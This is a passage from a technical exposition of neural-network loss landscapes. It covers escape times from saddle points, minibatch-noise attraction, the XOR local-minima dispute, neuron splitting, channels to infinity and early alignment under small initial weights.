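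A really long plateau therefore needs a very small $\lambda$, no downward curvature at all, or some process that makes the offset extremely small.

### Saddles without downward curvature

Deep networks with small weights have no downward curvature to use. Take a chain of $L$ linear neurons with one weight each ($L$ now counts layers and no longer stands for the loss). On the input 1 it returns the product $w_1w_2\cdots w_L$, and the correct answer is a positive number $c$. If all the weights start at the same small size $r$, they stay equal, and gradient flow gives

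$$\frac{dr}{dt}=(c-r^L)\,r^{L-1}\approx c\,r^{L-1}$$

For $L=2$ this is the strict saddle again, with $\lambda=c$. For $L\geq 3$ every second derivative at the origin is zero, so the saddle is non-strict. The relative growth rate $c\,r^{L-2}$ then shrinks with the weights themselves. Integrating from $r=\varepsilon$ to $r=1$ with the approximate equation gives

$$T\approx\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{c}\ \ (L=2),\qquad T\approx\frac{\varepsilon^{-(L-2)}-1}{(L-2)\,c}\ \ (L\geq 3)$$

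| Initial weight size $\varepsilon$ | $L=2$ | $L=3$ | $L=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2.3/c$ | $9/c$ | $50/c$ |
| 0.01 | $4.6/c$ | $99/c$ | $5{,}000/c$ |
| 0.001 | $6.9/c$ | $999/c$ | $500{,}000/c$ |

Almost all of this time passes while the weights are still close to their initial size. With four layers and $\varepsilon=0.01$, three quarters of it passes before $r$ doubles to 0.02. By then the output has grown from $10^{-8}$ to $1.6\times10^{-7}$, a change too small to see on a loss curve.

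Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that this also holds, with a correction, for networks with many weights per layer and smooth activations that pass through zero with a positive slope, such as tanh. The exponent depends on the number of layers that start small, not on the total depth. If $S$ layers start at scale $\varepsilon$ and the rest at ordinary size, the ordinary layers pass the signal on without weakening it, and $S$ replaces $L$ in the formulas. With $S=1$, the small layer grows at a constant rate, so the escape time hardly depends on $\varepsilon$. By the chain formula, a ten-layer network with $\varepsilon=0.01$ in every layer would need a time of the order of $10^{15}/c$ to escape. If only two of the ten layers start small, the delay is again logarithmic.

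The proof is difficult because the small layers have to grow together. In a linear network, gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers constant, as with $x^2-y^2$ in the two-weight model. With a nonlinear activation $\sigma$, this difference drifts. Rawal and DeWeese found that the drift depends on $z\sigma'(z)-\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the input to a neuron. For tanh this is about $-\frac{2}{3}z^3$ for small $z$, which is less than a millionth in magnitude at $z=0.01$, so the layers grow nearly together until the network has left the saddle.

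Here $c$ is replaced by $\Gamma$, the length of the vector $\mathbb{E}[yx]$, which is the average over the data of the target $y$ times the input $x$. The escape time is proportional to $1/\Gamma$. Contributions from different features of the target add as vectors, so they can cancel. In tests on 18 conditions, the prediction from $\Gamma$ was off by 0.8% on average, while summaries that ignored the angles between the features were off by 38% to 49%. Rawal and DeWeese also tested the law on photographs from CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits from MNIST. They fixed the unknown constant at one initial scale and closely predicted the escape times at the others. The predictions also held for ordinary gradient descent and for minibatches.

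The theory covers only the first escape, excludes ReLU because it is not differentiable at zero, and requires $\Gamma > 0$. Some simple targets, such as XOR, violate the last condition. If XOR's two inputs are coded as $-1$ and $1$, with target $1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they agree, the target is $-x_1x_2$. Its average product with either input is zero, so nothing pushes the network away from the origin at leading order.

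### A chain of saddles

A path can also reach a strict saddle with an extremely small offset because an earlier saddle has shrunk the offset. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a loss in $d$ dimensions where this happens repeatedly. At the first saddle, the loss falls along $x_1$ and rises along all the other coordinates. Once $x_1$ has grown enough, the path arrives near a second saddle, where the loss falls along $x_2$, and so on through $d$ saddles to a minimum.

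The trouble is that $x_2$ shrinks while the path waits for $x_1$ to grow. Let the downward curvature at each saddle be $\lambda$ and the upward curvature $\mu$. If the path leaves the first saddle at time $t_1$, then $x_2$ has shrunk by the factor $e^{-\mu t_1}$ and needs an extra time $\mu t_1/\lambda$ just to recover. The time at which the path leaves the second saddle is therefore at least

$$t_2\geq\Big(1+\frac{\mu}{\lambda}\Big)\,t_1$$

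The same factor applies at every later saddle, so the total time grows exponentially with their number.

With $\mu=\lambda$ and every coordinate starting at 0.1, the offset on arrival is 0.1 at the first saddle and is squared at each later one, giving 0.01, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-8}$ at the next three. Passing ten saddles takes 1,023 times as long as passing the first, or about $2{,}360/\lambda$ in total. On a computer the run might never finish, because the offset at the tenth saddle would be $10^{-512}$, which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

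The pieces of this loss join smoothly, and mirror images of the construction surround the origin, giving it $2^d$ equally good minima. Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a uniformly random point in the cube $[-1,1]^d$, with any step size up to $1/\ell$, stays away from every minimum for a number of steps exponential in $d$. A similar result holds for Gaussian starting points. The bounds on the loss and its derivatives grow only polynomially with $d$, so extreme steepness does not cause the delay.

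Small random kicks can keep plateaus from growing longer from one saddle to the next. Jin and colleagues' perturbed gradient descent moves the parameters to a random point in a small ball around the current one when the gradient is below a threshold and enough time has passed since the last kick. This replaces the tiny offset left by the earlier path with one about the size of the ball. If that size is 0.01, escaping each saddle takes at most about $4.6/\lambda$, and escaping ten takes at most about $46/\lambda$. On the loss function of Du and colleagues, this method gets close to a minimum in polynomially many steps with probability at least $1-e^{-d}$. In their simulations with 5 and 10 dimensions, the plateaus of plain gradient descent grew longer by a fixed factor from one saddle to the next, while those of the perturbed version stayed about the same length.

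It is less clear how much this matters for real training. The construction is a worst case, and its minima lie outside the region where the runs start. Du and colleagues suspected that a similar loss with minima inside the region would be just as slow, but left this open. They also note that when gradient descent is used to find the square root of a matrix, a reasonable random start keeps it away from all saddles. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) gives a two-dimensional function with an exponential delay, so the delay does not require many dimensions.

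### When minibatch noise keeps a run at the saddle

Stochastic gradient descent adds noise to every step. Du and colleagues expected this noise to help a run escape a saddle only if it reaches every direction. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the noise can also pull a run into a strict saddle.

What matters is whether the noise survives at the saddle itself. At what Ziyin and colleagues call a Type-I saddle, the gradients of individual examples differ from zero and cancel only on average, so a minibatch pushes the parameters off. At a Type-II saddle, the gradient of every single example is zero in the directions that lead out. Symmetries of the network, such as the freedom to swap two neurons, produce many saddles of this kind. Near one of them, with a single downhill direction, a step with learning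 rate $\eta$ multiplies the offset by $1-\eta h$, where $h$ is the curvature on the current minibatch and varies from step to step. The offset after many steps is a product of random factors. It tends to zero exactly when the average logarithm is negative:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln|1-\eta h|\big]<0$$

Expanding the logarithm for small $\eta$ shows that the saddle becomes attractive when the learning rate exceeds about $-2\,\mathbb{E}[h]/\mathbb{E}[h^2]$. The numerator measures the average pull away from the saddle, and the denominator includes the variation between minibatches.

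In one published example, the loss near the saddle is $-s\,uw$, where $u$ and $w$ are weights and $s$ is 1 for half of the data and another number for the rest. If that number is $-0.8$, the average loss is $-0.1\,uw$, a strict saddle that gradient descent on the full data leaves from almost any starting point. Training on one random example at a time with $\eta=0.5$ multiplies the sum $u+w$ by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Although the average factor is 1.05, one step of each kind multiplies the sum by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so in a typical run it shrinks by about 10% every two steps. The difference $u-w$ also shrinks, so the run approaches the saddle at $u=w=0$. For this loss, the saddle attracts nearby runs at learning rates between 0.25 and about 1.46. Above that range, the steps are so large that they move the run away from the saddle. Gradients vary less with larger minibatches, which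 raises the lower limit.

Theorems that rule out convergence to strict saddles do not contradict this, because they assume the exact gradient. Ziyin and colleagues also measured the delay in a ReLU network, where runs began to leave Type-I saddles immediately but left Type-II saddles only long after training had started.

### The XOR dispute

Researchers who watch only the loss can mistake a plateau for a minimum, and for years they did so with one of the smallest networks in use, the one for learning XOR. The XOR function returns 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. The standard network has two hidden neurons and one output neuron, all with the sigmoid activation $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and nine weights. Training often stopped short of the solution. *Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) recounts how experiments by Rumelhart and colleagues in 1986 suggested that the network had local minima, and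 how Lisboa and Perantonis published five supposed examples in 1991.

Hirose and colleagues, whose figures Bland reproduces, measured how often training failed for different ranges of initial weights. Every run failed when the weights started between $-0.05$ and $0.05$, none failed for ±0.5 or ±1, and half failed for ±5. They attributed the failures at small weights to a local minimum around zero.

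*XOR has no local minima* (Hamey, 1998) looks for paths along which training could leave each supposed minimum and proves that the problem has none. *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network* (Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers) proves that a path of strictly decreasing error leads from every finite setting of the weights to zero error. Regions of local minima exist only where hidden neurons saturate, meaning that their output is stuck at 0 or 1. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) explains that a sigmoid reaches this limit only at infinite weights, which is where the minima reported by Lisboa and Perantonis lie.

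This explains Hirose's measurements at both the smallest and largest initial weights. Runs with tiny initial weights start near a saddle and need more time than the experiment allowed, while large weights put the neurons close to saturation, where the slope is very small. Rounding makes the second problem worse. At an input of 20 the sigmoid is $1-2\times10^{-9}$, which single-precision arithmetic stores as exactly 1. The computed slope is then zero, and the run stops even though the true slope is not. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers note that experiments with higher numerical precision find fewer "local minima".

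In an even smaller XOR network, plotting the error against one weight at a time can make a saddle look like a minimum. The network has one hidden neuron and direct connections from the inputs to the output, with seven weights in total. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, proved that all its critical points with non-zero error are saddles. At one of them, changing any single weight either raises the error or leaves it at 0.32. But increasing both input weights of the hidden neuron by a small amount $a$ and lowering both direct weights by $a/4$ reduces the error by about $a^3/80$, which is about 0.00001 at $a=0.1$. The saddle is non-strict, meaning that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue there, and the error decreases only at third order.

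Another saddle is the point where all seven weights are zero. Batch training, which uses the average gradient, made no progress when started there. Training on one example at a time, with a learning rate of only 0.01, escaped and reached almost zero error.

Some networks do have local minima on XOR. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, found a region of true local minima with non-zero error in a network with three hidden neurons. This disproved a supposed theorem that a network with one fewer hidden neuron than training examples has no such minima.

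### Channels to infinity

Some stalled runs are in long channels where the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly, rather than at a saddle or a minimum. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found these channels by following gradient flow with precise solvers. In a channel, the input weights of two neurons converge to the same vector while their readout weights diverge, one towards $+\infty$ and the other towards $-\infty$.

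The two large outputs nearly cancel, and the remainder is useful. Suppose the input weights are $w+h\Delta$ and $w-h\Delta$, where $h$ is now a small number and $\Delta$ a fixed direction, and the readout weights are $a/2h$ and $-a/2h$. As $h$ shrinks, the pair computes

$$\frac{a}{2h}\Big(\sigma\big((w+h\Delta)\cdot x\big)-\sigma\big((w-h\Delta)\cdot x\big)\Big)\to a\,(\Delta\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)$$

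Along the channel, the combined output of the two neurons approaches the derivative of the activation multiplied by a linear function of the input. No pair with finite weights computes this function exactly, so the loss is always a little lower further along the channel.

Progress is hard to see because the slope along the channel flattens quickly as the weights grow. The pair's error shrinks like $h^2$, so if the readout weights have size $A$, the loss is above its limit by an amount roughly proportional to $1/A^2$. The slope is then proportional to $1/A^3$, and $A$ grows like the fourth root of time. Each doubling of the weights therefore takes about fifteen times as long as all the earlier training in the channel.

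Martinelli and colleagues trained networks with smooth activations and biases on several regression tasks, starting from ordinary random initialisations. In every task, runs had a substantial probability of ending in a channel, and this was more common when the target function was rougher. On the loss curve, these runs appear to have reached flat minima. Their losses are similar to those of finite minima, so a run that ends in a channel has not necessarily failed.

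Networks without biases can also stall where two neurons are duplicates. Copying a neuron and splitting its readout weight between the two copies leaves the output unchanged, and if the original network was at a critical point, so is the larger one, however the weight is split. The possible splits therefore form a line of critical points. Fukumizu and Amari proved that segments of this line can be local minima while the rest consists of saddles. Gradient flow that reaches such a segment stays there. According to Fukumizu and Amari, training on one example at a time wanders along the segment until it reaches the saddles at the end and leaves, which can take a very long time. In small networks without biases, Martinelli and colleagues found that between 10% and 30% of runs ended on such a segment. With biases, these stable segments almost disappeared.

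### Telling the cases apart

A small gradient is weak evidence of a minimum. In the four-layer chain with $c=1$ and all initial weights at 0.01, the gradient has length $2\times10^{-6}$, so a rule that stops training when this length is below $10^{-5}$ would end the run at its first step. With initial weights of 0.0005, the gradient is below the $10^{-9}$ threshold that Safran and Shamir used in their experiments, which is why they also checked the curvature.

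| Reason for the stall | Hessian | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict saddle | a clearly negative eigenvalue | a small random kick, after which the loss falls |
| Non-strict saddle | no negative eigenvalue, some equal to zero | change several weights together and look for a drop at higher order |
| Attraction by minibatch noise | a negative eigenvalue of the full-data loss | lower the learning rate or use the full data set with a small kick |
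| Saturated neurons | eigenvalues close to zero | repeat the calculation with more digits |
| Channel to infinity | a smallest eigenvalue near zero and a largest one that keeps growing | look for two neurons with merging input weights and growing readout weights of opposite sign |
| Minimum | all eigenvalues positive, apart from zeros that symmetries cause | a small kick, after which the loss returns to its old value |

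Symmetries produce zero eigenvalues at good solutions too, so only a zero eigenvalue that no symmetry explains calls for a look at higher orders.

The kick test also has to run long enough for the offset to grow, and the escape-time formula gives that time. If the most negative eigenvalue is $-0.03$ and the kick produces an offset of 0.01 along the corresponding eigenvector, the offset takes $\ln(100)/0.03$, or about 150 units of time, to reach 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is roughly 15,000 steps.

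## Why neural networks have saddle points near small initial weights

The saddle at the origin of the two-weight model has a counterpart in almost every network. Take a two-layer network and let $e(x)=f(x)-y$ be its error on an input $x$ with target $y$. The gradient of the squared loss for neuron $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}=\mathbb{E}\big[e(x)\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\big],\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=a_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(x)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,x\big]$$

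When all weights are zero, the second expression vanishes because $a_i=0$, and the first vanishes because a tanh or ReLU neuron with zero input weights outputs 0. The all-zero network is therefore a critical point whatever the data. (A sigmoid outputs ½ at zero, so there the errors also have to average to zero, as they do on XOR.)

Close to zero a tanh network is almost linear, and its loss is approximately

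$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[y^2]-\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,w_i\cdot\mathbb{E}[yx]$$

Let $\Gamma$ again be the length of $\mathbb{E}[yx]$. Each neuron contributes one Hessian eigenvalue $-\Gamma$, one eigenvalue $\Gamma$ and $d-1$ zeros. If $\Gamma$ is positive, the origin is a strict saddle with one downhill direction per neuron. With two or more neurons, the starting points that lead to the origin form a set with too few dimensions to divide the parameter space, so this saddle delays training but does not separate basins.

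Deep networks also have a saddle at the origin. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) found that this saddle dominates the start of gradient descent from small weights. They study the "escape directions" along which training leaves the origin, which play the same role as Hessian eigenvectors at a strict saddle.

### Neurons that start identical stay identical

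The other saddles come from permutation symmetry, which means that swapping hidden neurons doesn't change the function. If two neurons have the same input weights and the same readout weight, the formulas above give them the same gradient. Gradient descent then updates them identically at every step, so the network behaves like a network with one fewer neuron.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved this for gradient flow on any smooth loss that is symmetric in its units. They also proved that neurons that start different never become equal in finite time. Such neurons can only approach equality as time goes to infinity, if a critical point with equal neurons attracts them.

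Their illustration has just two weights, each a "unit" of its own:

$$L(w_1,w_2)=\ln\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(w_1+w_2-3)^2+(w_1w_2-2)^2\big]\Big)$$

The loss is zero at $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, which are the same solution with the weights swapped. The lowest point on the line $w_1=w_2$ has both weights at $\sqrt[3]{3}$, about 1.44, where the loss is about 0.01. This point is a strict saddle because the curvature across the line is −0.08. A run that starts with one weight slightly larger ends with that weight at 2 and the other at 1, while a run that starts on the line never leaves it.

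The line is a separatrix here only because each unit has a single weight. A real neuron has $d+1$ weights, so the set where two neurons have the same weights has $d+1$ fewer dimensions than the parameter space. Paths can go around such a set, although they may spend a long time near it.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) applies the same argument to the kernels of convolutional networks and the heads of attention layers. With some activations, gradient descent preserves other constraints besides equality between units. If a unit with zero weights always outputs zero, its weights stay at zero. In ReLU networks, two neurons with proportional weights keep them proportional, and in linear networks any linear dependence between neurons persists. Each such constraint lowers the effective width of the network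 by one.

### Splitting one neuron into two

A network with copied neurons behaves like a smaller network. Fukumizu and Amari found that copying a neuron turns each critical point of the smaller network into a line of critical points in the larger one. Later papers call this construction neuron splitting.

Take a critical point of the small network and one of its neurons, with input weights $w$ and a non-zero readout weight $a$. Its gradient is zero, so

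$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[e(x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x\big]=0$$

We can replace the neuron with two copies that keep the input weights $w$ and have readout weights $\gamma a$ and $(1-\gamma)a$. Their outputs add up to the old one, so the function and the errors $e(x)$ do not change. The gradient of each copy contains the same two averages, with the second multiplied by $\gamma a$ or $(1-\gamma)a$, so it is still zero. This holds for every $\gamma$, including negative numbers and numbers above 1, so these zero-gradient points form an infinite line.

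Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, add the converse, that a point produced by splitting a neuron is critical only if the original point was. They also cover splitting a neuron into any number $k$ of copies, which gives a flat set of dimension $k-1$. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) gives the general result, called the "embedding principle", that the loss landscape of a wide network contains the critical points of all narrower ones.

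Whether a point on the line is a minimum or a saddle depends on what happens when the copies part. Move the input weights of the first copy by $(1-\gamma)\Delta$ and those of the second by $-\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small vector. The first-order changes in their outputs cancel, because $\gamma(1-\gamma)-(1-\gamma)\gamma=0$. At second order the combined output changes by $\frac{1}{2}a\,\gamma(1-\gamma)\,\sigma''(w\cdot x)(\Delta\cdot x)^2$, and the loss changes by

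$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma(1-\gamma)\;\Delta^{\!\top} H_{\text{in}}\,\Delta,\qquad H_{\text{in}}=a\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(x)\,\sigma''(w\cdot x)\,x x^{\top}\big]$$

Ding and colleagues call the $d\times d$ matrix $H_{\text{in}}$ the inner Hessian. The factor $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ is positive between 0 and 1 and negative outside, so the sign of the loss change flips at those two values. Suppose the small network is at a minimum where all Hessian eigenvalues are positive. Fukumizu and Amari proved that the line then looks like this:

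| Eigenvalues of $H_{\text{in}}$ | $0<\gamma<1$ | $\gamma<0$ or $\gamma>1$ |
|---|---|---|
| all positive | minima | saddles |
| all negative | saddles | minima |
| some of each sign | saddles | saddles |

The points $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$ are saddles in every case. Ding and colleagues proved that if the small network is at a saddle, every point on the line is also a saddle, because the two copies can move together along the original downhill path. They also extended the table to more than two copies. The minima are the points where every copy has a positive share of the readout weight if the inner Hessian is positive, and the points where exactly one share is positive and the others are negative if it is negative.

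Minima on the line become rarer as the number of inputs $d$ grows, because all $d$ eigenvalues of the inner Hessian need the same sign. With one input and no bias, the inner Hessian is a single number, so part of the line consists of local minima unless that number is zero. Fukumizu and Amari checked such a case numerically by generating 100 noisy examples of a two-neuron sigmoid function and finding the best one-neuron fit, which had input weight 0.475, readout weight 0.984 and an inner Hessian of 1.910. They then split the neuron evenly and evaluated the loss at a million random points close by, all of which had a higher loss than the split network. With two inputs and a three-neuron tanh network, the inner Hessian had eigenvalues of both signs in many of their trials, and they had to search for data sets where it did not.

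This fits Martinelli and colleagues' observation that small networks without biases often end on such stretches, while networks with biases almost never do. A bias acts as an extra input that is always 1, so it adds a row and a column to the matrix. For the same errors and the same neuron, this addition can turn a definite matrix into one with both positive and negative eigenvalues, but it cannot do the reverse.

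### Why the line is felt as a plateau

A path slows down near the line, as it would near any saddle. Where the line consists of saddles, the escape rate depends on $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ times an eigenvalue of the inner Hessian. This product can be tiny if $\gamma$ is close to 0 or 1, or if the small network already fits well. A good fit leaves small errors $e(x)$, and because the inner Hessian is an average over these errors, the larger network then has little curvature to escape along.

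Where the line consists of minima, only noise can move a run on to the saddles. Fukumizu and Amari measured how long this took in their three-neuron network, starting close to a split minimum and training on one example at a time. The error hardly changed for about 50,000 passes through the data, then fell steeply as the input weights of the two copies suddenly moved away from their common value.

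Noise can also prolong a plateau. Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020) studied the same kind of model, trained on one example at a time, and found that the randomness held the parameters near the degenerate set, making learning much slower than with the exact gradient. Both neurons receive the same random example at every step, and a shared random input can synchronise two similar systems.

### Counting the symmetry-induced critical points

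Splitting produces many critical sets, because any neuron can be the one with copies and the copies can sit at any position. For an $r$-neuron critical point in a network of width $m$, Şimşek and colleagues counted

$$G(r,m)=r^{m}-r\,(r-1)^{m}+\binom{r}{2}(r-2)^{m}-\cdots$$

separate flat sets of dimension $m-r$, where the sum ends with the power of 1. This is the number of ways to assign $m$ neurons to $r$ types so that every type occurs. The first term counts all assignments, and the later terms correct for those that leave a type out. For $r=2$ and $m=3$ it gives six: either type can be the one that occurs twice, and the remaining neuron can be in any of three positions.

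They compared this with the number $T(r^*,m)$ of flat sets that make up the global minima, where $r^*$ is the smallest width that reaches zero loss. $T$ is larger than $G(r^*,m)$ because a perfect solution can also contain idle neurons, which contribute nothing, such as a neuron with zero readout weight and arbitrary input weights. When the loss is above zero, adding an idle neuron to a critical point does not generally produce another critical point, because the gradient for its readout weight vanishes only at special input weights. For $r^*=2$ and $m=3$ there are twelve sets of global minima, six with a copied neuron and six with an idle one.

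The formulas give the following numbers for a task that needs ten neurons, if each smaller width has one critical point up to reordering:

| Network width | Sets of non-global critical points | Sets of global minima | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.9\times10^{7}$ | $3.6\times10^{6}$ | 27 |
| 12 | $1.9\times10^{10}$ | $9.1\times10^{9}$ | 2.1 |
| 13 | $2.4\times10^{11}$ | $2.6\times10^{11}$ | 0.94 |
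| 15 | $3.5\times10^{13}$ | $1.4\times10^{14}$ | 0.26 |

According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the ratio drops below one at roughly 1.5 times the teacher's width, whatever the distribution of the teacher's weights. With several hidden layers of equal width, the ratios multiply, so adding layers moves the overall ratio further above or below one.

These ratios are weak evidence of how often training fails, because all the sets have zero volume and a count of them is not the probability of reaching them. The count also leaves out critical points that don't arise from symmetry. Şimşek and colleagues left open whether all the symmetry-induced points are strict saddles, and the table of minima and saddles above shows that some are not.

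### ReLU networks and escape neurons

The inner Hessian $H_{\text{in}}$ contains $\sigma''$, which for ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink. On a finite data set, $H_{\text{in}}$ is therefore zero if no training input lies exactly on a neuron's kink. Two copies of a ReLU neuron can then move slightly apart without changing the output on any example, as long as the readout-weighted average of their input weights stays the same, so splitting the neuron in this way cannot lower the loss. For the population loss with Gaussian inputs, the input distribution covers the kink, so the average that defines $H_{\text{in}}$ is not zero, and separating the copies can lower the loss.

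So a finite data set needs a different account of how training leaves a saddle, which Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025) gave in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*. Because of the kinks, they define a stationary point as a point from which no direction has a downhill slope. For a network with one output, an escape neuron at such a point is a neuron whose readout weight is zero and whose output would correlate with the errors if its input weights were turned slightly in some direction.

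Two small changes to the neuron's weights can then lower the loss. Turning the input weights by a small amount $s$ leaves the loss unchanged, because the neuron's readout weight $a$ is zero. After the turn, the loss has a slope of size proportional to $s$ in $a$, so giving $a$ the right sign lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $s|a|$. This is a second-order decrease, just as at a strict saddle. Wu and colleagues proved that a stationary point of a one-output network is a local minimum exactly when it has no escape neurons. They also proved that every path that lowers the loss from a stationary point changes the weights of at least one escape neuron.

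Small initial weights further restrict which saddles gradient flow can approach. During gradient flow, $\|w_i\|^2-a_i^2$ stays constant for each ReLU neuron, as $x^2-y^2$ does in the two-weight model. If the input weights $w_i$ and output weight $a_i$ start close to zero, $\|w_i\|$ and $|a_i|$ therefore stay nearly equal. An escape neuron has $a_i=0$, so at a saddle near the path its input weights must also be close to zero, meaning the neuron has hardly grown since the start.

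Wu and colleagues followed this in a network with 50 ReLU neurons and five training examples. The initial weights had a standard deviation of $5\times10^{-6}$, and training ran for 500,000 steps. The loss had three plateaus. The network left the first after about 42,000 steps and the second after about 152,000, each time because a group of tiny neurons grew. On the third plateau, the only tiny neurons left were dead on all five examples. The theorem implies that this plateau is a local minimum, and small random changes to the final weights never lowered the loss.

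Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in a wider range of architectures. The saddles reached in training had units at zero, or units with proportional or linearly dependent weights. Copying neurons exactly, a construction that works for every activation function, did not account for these saddles. Neuron splitting proves that many saddles exist, but networks trained from small weights mostly reach those where some neurons have yet to grow.

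### The two-neuron tanh network

The smallest smooth network with both kinds of saddle has one input, two tanh neurons and no biases. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato trained

$$f(x)=a_1\tanh(w_1x)+a_2\tanh(w_2x)$$

on 100 Gaussian inputs with labels from $2\tanh(x)$, a function that needs only one neuron. One data set had exact labels. The other had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on every label. Gradient descent ran for 2 million steps.

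Training began in nearly the same way on both data sets. The error first plateaued near the region where the network reduces to a smaller one, and the network then drifted slowly through the near-optimal region, where $f$ is close to $2\tanh(x)$. With exact labels, the training error later fell again, but with noisy labels it stayed flat until the network moved to a final attractor, a solution that uses the second neuron to fit the noise.

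Maleknia and Sato counted two unstable directions on the plateau and usually one near the optimum. Both numbers follow from the calculations above. The all-zero network has one downhill direction per neuron, with $\Gamma=\mathbb{E}[2x\tanh(x)]\approx1.2$. Near the optimum, the relevant line comes from splitting the best one-neuron fit. With one input, its inner Hessian is a single number, so there is at most one downhill direction. The errors of the one-neuron fit are almost pure noise, which mostly averages out over 100 examples, and a rough estimate of the Hessian's magnitude is 0.02 or less. At that size, escape is at least sixty times slower than from the origin.

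Maleknia and Sato conclude that the true solution is an attractor without noise and a saddle with any amount of it. Taken literally, this conflicts with one of their proofs. At the true solution, the error on each example is minus the label noise, and the gradient averages these errors, weighted by the neurons' outputs. They proved that this average is non-zero for almost every draw of the noise, so the true solution is not a critical point. The slope there is gentle, about 0.01 for these settings. The critical points are next to it, on the line from the best one-neuron fit. That fit differs slightly from $2\tanh(x)$ because it fits the noisy labels.

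They also proved that the final attractor, the global minimum of the training loss, is unique up to swapping neurons and flipping signs, with a probability that approaches 1 as the noise shrinks. The theorem requires at least as many examples as parameters, and weights that stay bounded. In some runs the weights instead follow channels to infinity. The proof also assumes that the functions the network can express form a smooth surface. This is true for most weights but not where two neurons coincide or one is idle, as at the true solution of this two-neuron experiment.

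The route from saddle to saddle to attractor is a conjecture based on the numerical runs, some of which used a four-neuron network. The claim that every start reaches the unique minimum unless some neurons are exactly identical is also a conjecture based on these runs, and a theorem of Fukumizu and Amari contradicts it. With one input and no bias, a non-zero inner Hessian always makes part of the line a stretch of local minima, which attracts a region of starting points with positive volume. All the runs that Maleknia and Sato report reached the same solution, so this region may be small for their data. But if noise in the data makes the inner Hessian positive, a run that comes close enough to the middle of the line, with both readout weights positive, stays there and fits the data only as well as a single neuron would.

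## What small initial weights do first, and learning in stages

A network with small random weights starts near the saddle at the origin, and the loss stays flat while it escapes. During this plateau, the neurons turn towards a few directions that depend on the data. Each neuron's starting angle determines which direction it turns towards, so much of the outcome is settled before the loss begins to fall.

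### Neurons turn before they grow

While all the weights are small, the network's output is close to zero, so the error on an input $x$ with label $y$ is about $-y$. Each neuron then moves independently of the others. For a ReLU neuron with input weights $w$ and readout weight $a$, gradient flow becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=a\,D(w),\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=w\cdot D(w),\qquad D(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{w\cdot x>0\}\,y\,x\big]$$

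The vector $D(w)$ is the average of label times input over all examples, counting zero for those that do not activate the neuron. It depends on the direction of $w$ but not on its length.

Suppose that $|a|=\|w\|$ at the start. Gradient flow preserves this equality, and the readout weight keeps its sign $s$. Writing $w=ru$, with length $r$ and unit direction $u$, gives one equation for the size and one for the direction:

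$$\frac{d\ln r}{dt}=s\,u\cdot D(u),\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=s\,\big(D(u)-(u\cdot D(u))\,u\big)$$

The length $r$ does not appear in the second equation, so a neuron that starts a thousand times smaller changes direction just as fast. But its length grows exponentially at a rate of at most $\|D\|$, so growing from $r_0$ to 1 takes at least $\ln(1/r_0)/\|D\|$.

For example, suppose $D$ is the same vector of length 1 for every direction, and a neuron with a positive readout weight starts at right angles to it. After a time $t$, the angle $\varphi$ between the neuron and $D$ satisfies $\tan(\varphi/2)=e^{-t}$, and the neuron's length has grown by a factor of $\cosh t$. At $t=3$ the angle has fallen to 6 degrees and the weights are ten times their initial length. If the initial length was 0.001, the neuron's output is still only about $10^{-4}$. The length reaches 1 at time 7.6, or at time 14.5 if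 it started at $10^{-6}$.

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, derived these two equations and gave the first general account of this phase, now known as early alignment. Their argument assumes infinitely small initial weights. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved a version for a finite initial scale $\lambda$. At time $\varepsilon\ln(1/\lambda)/D_{\max}$, all neurons are still small, and almost all of them either point in one of a few special directions or respond to no example. Here $D_{\max}$ is the largest length of $D(w)$ and $\varepsilon$ is any number below ⅓. The bound on $\lambda$ does not depend on the number of neurons. The theorem leaves out neurons that start almost exactly opposite to their $D(w)$, because these can turn arbitrarily slowly.

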